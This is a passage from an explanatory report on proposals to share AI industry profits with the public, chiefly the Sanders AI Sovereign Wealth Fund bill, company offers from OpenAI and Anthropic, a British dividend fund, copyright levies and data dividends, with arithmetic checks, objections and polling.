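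When the agency gives a developer computing time, access may be a better return than money. The agency could require the developer to release the model's weights, publish its training methods or give public universities a fixed amount of free use. Releasing the weights costs the developer more than the other two, because competitors can then sell the same model. Whichever term it chooses, the agency will attract mainly universities and smaller firms, because the leading laboratories don't need its computing time.

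Governments have more bargaining power over data that only they hold. A national health service with decades of linked scans and diagnoses has something that a company can't crawl or easily buy elsewhere. Four terms from the precedents would carry over well:

- The licence is non-exclusive, since one company's use of the records does not use them up.
- It expires after a few years, as the cisplatin licence did, so that the company has to return and negotiate.
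- The health service pays no more for the resulting tool than the lowest price any other buyer gets. Unlike "reasonable", this is something an auditor can check.
- If the company breaks the price term, the health service can offer the same data to its competitors on better terms, as with ddI.

The contract must also specify what happens to the trained model when the licence ends, because the company can return the records but can't easily remove what the model learned from them. The health service doesn't own its patients' interest in privacy, so no royalty rate can replace their consent or limits on how the records are used.

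Research grants are the least promising place for a royalty. March-in rights and patent royalties apply only where there is a patent, and much of the public research behind frontier models was published as papers and open code. An agency could ask grant holders to charge for commercial use of their methods, but then fewer people would use them, and wide use is much of what the public pays for. Royalties also add up. If a model drew on 20 funded projects and each charged a 3 per cent royalty on sales, the developer would owe 60 per cent of its sales. Funders would have to agree on a combined limit and how to share it, which brings back the problem of choosing a rule for dividing the value of a joint product. Requiring grant holders to publish their code and data openly avoids these problems, but companies then get the results free, like everyone else.

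The main limit of these clauses is that they bind only the people who sign them, and only for support given afterwards. The laboratories have already collected the papers and web pages, and no agreement with a funder or a writer obliged them to pay. A clause written today would recover none of the 28 per cent credited to public data and science in the invented middle case.

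## Proposals to share AI rents with the public

AI companies would compensate the public for the text and research they have already used only if a new law required it or they gave voluntarily. Politicians, companies and researchers have proposed both. Their plans differ in what they would charge, at what rate, who would get the money and why. The largest is the American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which Sanders introduced in the US Senate on 18 June 2026.

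### The Sanders bill

The bill would tax every company that takes in more than $200 million a year from AI. Under the U.S. Senate text, AI business includes AI data centres, the chips, computers and networking equipment that go into them, advanced robotics, and the sale of models trained with at least 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A company would owe a 50% stake in itself even if its receipts exceeded the threshold by only $1 million.

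Each company would pay by issuing enough new stock for the Treasury to own half of every class of shares. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million. The American Action Forum, which opposes the bill, points out that this would override the boards and shareholder votes that normally control new share issues. A company that paid too little would owe 60 per cent instead.

Sanders's bill would also tax every later issue of shares, including shares that staff receive as pay, although his Senate office describes the tax as "one-time". For each new share, the company would have to give the fund another. Suppose a company is worth $100 billion, half of it owned by the fund, and raises $10 billion from new investors. Of the resulting $110 billion, the fund owns $55 billion and the new investors own $10 billion, so the old private owners' stake falls from $50 billion to $45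 billion. In effect, they pay a 50 per cent tax on new capital. That would matter a good deal to a company that raises as much capital as Anthropic.

A company with other lines of business would have 90 days to split off its AI business. The two companies could not share directors, lend to each other or form joint ventures. Google could not keep its models and its search engine under one owner, and Elon Musk would have to undo the merger of xAI into SpaceX.

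Seven commissioners would run the fund. The president would choose them from lists drawn up by congressional leaders, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party, and none could hold a financial interest in a company the bill taxes. They would vote the fund's shares and appoint representatives to company boards, with instructions to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. The representatives could pursue those goals even if that reduced a company's profits. With exactly half of the votes, the fund could block a decision but not pass one alone.

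### Checking the $7 trillion and the $1,000

Sanders's office estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and that paying out 5 per cent a year would give everyone in America more than $1,000. Five per cent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of roughly 340 million people. Those payments would use the whole $350 billion, leaving nothing for health care, education and housing, which the bill would also have the fund support. The bill authorises the spending, but Congress would have to pass another law to release the money.

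Sanders's estimate that half of the companies would be worth $7 trillion implies that together they are worth $14 trillion. At their late-2026 valuations, Anthropic ($1.75 trillion) and OpenAI ($1.25 trillion) together make up $3 trillion, or 21 per cent, of that. OpenAI was worth less when Sanders made his estimate, and Brave New Coin's *OpenAI Calls for New Deal-Scale Policy Overhaul to Prepare America for Superintelligence* valued it at $852 billion that spring. Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026) puts Nvidia at about $5 trillion, or 36 per cent of the $14 trillion.

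The other $6 trillion would have to come from other chipmakers, data-centre operators and the AI arms of companies such as Google, Meta and SpaceX, which the market does not price separately. Between 36 and 79 per cent of the fund would come from businesses that don't train frontier models, depending on how much of that $6 trillion belongs to businesses that do. Much of the money would therefore come from companies that mostly sell equipment. Sanders justifies the tax on the grounds that the models learned from people's books, code and articles, but a chipmaker benefits from those only indirectly, through demand for its chips.

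The source of the yearly payments is also unclear. The bill forbids payouts that would require the fund to sell shares, and Sanders told reporters that the money would come from dividends. He acknowledged that many AI firms make no profit, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*.

For the fund to receive $350 billion, the companies would have to pay $700 billion in dividends, because the private owners of the other half would get the same amount. Nvidia's latest quarterly net income is equivalent to $261 billion a year. If it paid out all of that, the fund would get about $131 billion, or $380 a person. OpenAI and Anthropic, which both reported operating losses, would add little or nothing.

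The LPE Project, which supports the plan, suggests regularly selling some shares or borrowing against them. Selling would conflict with the bill as written. Borrowing $350 billion each year would create $3.5 trillion of debt in ten years, or half of the fund's starting value, before interest. That could still work if the shares' growth rate exceeded the interest rate, but the public would be investing with borrowed money.

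When a reporter asked what would happen if the companies continued to make no profit, Sanders answered that Americans "are not going to lose any money", because they would get the shares for nothing (Munis (2026), in *'Make AI work for ordinary people'*). The Treasury would pay nothing, but some of the owners whose stakes would shrink are public bodies. Hornstein, in *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*, reports that some of the biggest public pension plans stand to gain from Anthropic. The tax would halve their holdings, so teachers and police officers would be paying into the fund through their pensions.

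### What the companies and the White House have offered

In an April 2026 policy paper, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund that would make long-term investments in AI companies and the wider economy and pay the returns to citizens. Quartz's *OpenAI’s policy roadmap proposes ways to share AI wealth and support workers* reports that AI firms would provide the initial money. According to The Decoder, the paper also acknowledges that the gains could concentrate in "a small number of firms like OpenAI". In *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI calls these ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". A critic writing for Tech Policy Press called the paper a "policymercial" that offered product marketing instead of workable policy.

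The Free Press Journal later described talks on a more specific offer, in which OpenAI would donate up to 5 per cent of its shares to the government, though no final terms had been agreed. According to Moon's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (2026), the Financial Times reported in July that Altman had suggested that every leading AI company give 5 per cent. But The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders’ AI bill would hand the public half of OpenAI* (2026) describes an offer to Sanders of 5 per cent of profits, which he dismissed as an attempt to buy off the public.

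These offers differ greatly in value. Five per cent of profits is worth nothing when a company loses money, whereas 5 per cent of OpenAI's shares at a valuation of $1.25 trillion is worth $62.5 billion. If a fund paid out 5 per cent of that each year, every American would get about $9 a year. Adding the same stake in Anthropic would raise the payment to about $22.

Sanders's bill also lists Anthropic among the industry leaders that support a fund, but this overstates what the company has proposed. The bill quotes Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), which surveys ideas, many of them from outside economists. Anthropic said these ideas did not necessarily represent its own positions.

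Anthropic's plan (Anthropic, 2026) depends on the level of unemployment. At about 5 per cent, close to the 4.3 per cent that Fortune (2026) reported in June, it would give every American an investment account, funded partly with shares in AI companies. Young adults and workers whose jobs AI threatens would be among the first to receive one. For unemployment above its historical peaks, Anthropic lists wealth funds, levies on AI use and "digital dividends" among the options, but says it is "not yet ready to advocate" any of them. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its chief executive, Amodei, suggests paying for a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or capital gains.

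In Anthropic's framework, companies should share their returns if those returns become "transformative", regardless of how much the public contributed to the models. Under that reasoning, someone who lost a job to AI would have a claim even if no public text had gone into the models. A retired nurse would have no special claim for having answered health questions online.

President Trump told reporters in June that "pieces could be given to the American public", which would become a partner in the AI companies (Deutscher 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). He gave no percentage. Munis cites a Semafor report that Trump's officials disagreed about the method. Lutnick wanted a wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, the government's investment accounts for children.

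### A British fund tied to public assets

Liam Byrne, a British member of parliament, proposed a National AI Dividend Fund in August 2026. The fund would take a share of the gains "when public capital, infrastructure, data and other scarce assets help create private value" (Byrne 2026, *A Piece of the Machine*). He wants data centres built faster and thinks voters will resist unless they benefit from them. In a May poll by King's College London, 65 per cent of the British public expected the economic benefits of AI to go mainly to wealthy investors and large companies, and 7 per cent expected society to share them fairly.

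The first public asset on his list is electricity. Another 315 data-centre projects have applied to connect to the British grid, although some applications are probably speculative, and companies such as Microsoft have received connection dates as late as 2033. A faster connection is much easier to value than open web text, because the original date shows when the data centre would otherwise have connected. Suppose a data centre that earns an economic rent of £50 million a year connects in 2029 instead of 2033. The four extra years are worth about £200 million in rent, before discounting, and the state can ask for part of that before agreeing to the earlier date.

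Byrne's plan is therefore closer to a public-return clause than to the Sanders bill, and like such a clause, it would collect nothing for past use. It would also favour companies that could pay for a place near the front of the queue, unless the government set the terms in advance and offered them to everyone.

### Paying creators, and paying everyone for data

Some governments want the money to go to writers and artists. One way is a compulsory licence, under which the law lets anyone use a work without permission in return for a set fee. The United States has had one for songs since 1909. Once somebody has released a recording of a song, others may record it too if they pay the standard rate. Many European countries instead add a levy to the price of copying devices or blank discs, because nobody can track what people copy at home. Collecting societies divide the money among rights-holders.

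In December 2025, India's industry department published a plan to let AI developers train on any work they could lawfully access, without owners being able to refuse. Once developers were selling a product, they would pay part of their revenue to a central collecting body, at a rate set by a government-appointed committee. Brazil's Senate passed a bill in December 2024 that would make developers pay for protected works used in training, and sent it to the lower house. In the European Union, a 2019 copyright directive lets owners opt out of commercial text mining, so they can charge for permission, but it sets no fee. The European Parliament has since called for fair payment from AI companies in a non-binding resolution.

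A levy can raise a large total and still pay each author very little. OpenAI and Anthropic together take in about $108 billion a year, so an illustrative 2 per cent levy would raise $2.2 billion. GPT-6 Astra learned from at least 7 trillion words. Spread evenly over 7 trillion words, the levy would pay about 0.03 cents a word, or $22 a year for a novel of 70,000 words. Paying by influence instead of length would require data-valuation methods that no outsider can yet run on a frontier model. Collecting societies also pay the owners who register with them, so a professional novelist would probably get a cheque and someone who posts on forums would not. Novelists who had refused permission for their work to be used would lose the right to refuse.

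A data dividend would pay ordinary people for companies' use of their data. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, called for one in 2019 without specifying a rate or a method. In the hypothetical middle case, public data accounted for 18.5 per cent of $20 billion in rent, or $3.7 billion a year. That is about $11 for each American, or 45 cents for each person in the world. An equal payment would be cheap to administer but would not reflect who wrote what.

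A token tax would not be based on contributions to AI models. In *Position*, Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026) call for research on such a tax, a surcharge on the use of AI models collected at the point of sale, as a way to protect public revenue when AI replaces workers. It would bring in money even from companies that make no profit, but customers would pay part of it through higher prices.

### Where the rates come from

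| Proposal | What it would charge | Rate | Who would receive it | Reason for paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | All shares in companies with over $200 million in AI receipts | 50% | The American public, through a federal fund | AI rests on humanity's knowledge |
| OpenAI's reported offer | Shares in leading AI companies | Up to 5% | American citizens, through a fund | A stake in growth |
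| Anthropic's accounts | Shares in AI companies, among other sources | Not set | Individual Americans | Preparing for job losses |
| Byrne's fund | Gains that public assets helped to create | "A share" | The British public | Use of public assets |
| India's licence | Developers' revenue | For a committee to set | Rights-holders | Use of copyrighted work |

None of these rates is based on a measurement of what the public contributed. The findings in Sanders's bill assert that AI draws its value from "humanity's collective intelligence" but give no figure for that contribution.

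The invented company from earlier, with $100 billion of capital, shows how the two numerical rates compare with the estimates of the public share. It earned $30 billion a year, of which $20 billion was rent. Owning half of the company would entitle the public to $15 billion a year, or 75 per cent of the rent, which is above the high estimate of 52 per cent. A 5 per cent stake would bring $1.5 billion, or 7.5 per cent of the rent, which is below the low estimate of 9 per cent. The public would need a stake of about 19 per cent to collect the middle estimate of 28 per cent.

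A stake in a company is a claim on all of its profit, including the normal return on capital, so the stake that matches the public's share of the rent is always a smaller percentage than that share. The gap narrows as rent makes up more of the profit. The stake could therefore be well above 19 per cent for a very profitable company, but could not exceed 28 per cent in the middle case.

### Objections and replies

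Tad DeHaven, an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the government cannot be a neutral regulator of companies it partly owns. Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* quotes him on the government's many roles, including buying from, taxing and investigating AI companies. Schneier on Security, which does not oppose taking shares outright, raises a similar concern. If Nvidia doubled in value, the fund's Nvidia shares would too, giving its managers a reason to support chip sales as eagerly as any private investor. R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* focuses more on the opposite risk, that the government would use its shares to control the companies.

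The bill has safeguards against both. Commissioners could hold no AI investments, would have to publish their votes every quarter and could not coordinate the behaviour of competing companies. Their only financial goal would be solvency. But if Congress paid out the full amount, every 10 per cent fall in AI share prices would cut the annual payment by about $100 a person, so voters would see their payments fall if a safety rule hurt the companies.

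Any tax gives a government some financial interest in the companies that pay it, and the US Treasury already gains when Nvidia's profits rise. Owning half of the shares would strengthen that interest, and distributing the proceeds as cheques labelled as AI money would strengthen it further. Non-voting shares would prevent political control but leave the financial interest in place.

DeHaven also rejects the comparison with oil. Sanders's office cites Norway and Alaska, and the bill's findings mention Alaska's Permanent Fund, which has paid residents a dividend from oil wealth for decades. DeHaven replies that those governments already owned or controlled the resource. This is a strong objection to Sanders's argument, because most of the text the models learned from is under private copyright and much of the rest is free for anyone to use. Oil also gets used up, unlike text. The ownership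 objection is weak against Byrne's plan where the state controls the asset.

Sanders can justify his bill without the comparison, since governments tax many things they never owned. But the bill is then a very large tax on one industry, and it needs the ordinary arguments for taxing that industry more than others. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, has called it "straight up confiscation of property". The bill describes the charge as an excise tax on an activity, which matters because the US Constitution makes a federal tax on property itself very hard to levy. Opponents would certainly challenge that description in court.

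Schena describes a sovereign wealth fund as a way to invest surplus state revenue. The US government has no surplus, and economists on the left and right have warned that it would have to borrow to build up such a fund (Prospect). If the government collected the shares as a tax, it would not have to borrow to buy them. But if it sent the dividends to households while running a deficit, it would have to borrow an equal amount to fund its other spending.

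Companies might also move abroad. Under the bill, a foreign company that took over an American AI business would still count as American if the American business's old shareholders owned more than half of the combined company, unless that company had substantial business in its new home country. The US government would have much less power over a laboratory founded abroad. A tax at the point of sale is harder to escape because it depends on where the customer is.

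Share prices may fall, and the tax itself could contribute if investors expected the fund to put other goals ahead of profit. If the companies lost a third of their value, the fund would be worth $4.7 trillion and the annual payment would drop to about $690. Alaska's dividend has varied even more, from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025. Households could not safely rely on such a payment for rent.

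### Public support and the law

Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reports the poll behind the seven-in-ten figure. The company surveyed 1,690 American adults between 18 and 29 June and asked each of them one of two versions of a question. In the version without Sanders's name, 69 per cent supported the proposal, including 82 per cent of Democrats and 59 per cent of Republicans. In the version with his name, 64 per cent supported it, including 48 per cent of Republicans.

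Gizmodo's *Over 2/3 of Americans Support Bernie Sanders-Style AI Stock Ownership Plan* prints the version of the poll question that names Sanders. It describes legislation that would require AI companies "to transfer 50% of their stock" to "a fund owned by the American ...". Respondents chose whether to support or oppose the legislation. The question did not mention the forced break-ups, the effect on pension funds or the lack of dividends. If about half of the sample saw each version, the margin of error for the gap between them is five to six points, so the five-point drop may be due to chance.

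Poll wording can matter a great deal when an idea is unfamiliar. In Napolitan News Service's *Survey of 1,000 Registered Voters* (2025), 36 per cent favoured a federal sovereign wealth fund, 37 per cent opposed it and 27 per cent were unsure. The question did not say where the money would come from, and only a quarter of the voters said they knew what a sovereign wealth fund was. The Verasight result is good evidence that Americans like the idea of owning part of the AI industry, but weaker evidence that they would support this bill after a campaign against it.

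Sanders's bill, S.4825, had not become law by December 2026. U.S. Senate records show that it went to the Finance Committee on the day he introduced it. It had no cosponsors then, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027. The OpenAI donation had no agreed terms when newspapers reported it, and the Indian plan and the Brazilian bill needed further approval at the dates given above.

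The closest existing US program is the children's accounts that Bessent wanted to use. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, these accounts can hold only index funds, so Congress would have to change the rules before the government could put donated OpenAI shares into them. Index funds that track the largest American companies already hold Nvidia, so children with these accounts may own a very small part of the AI industry.
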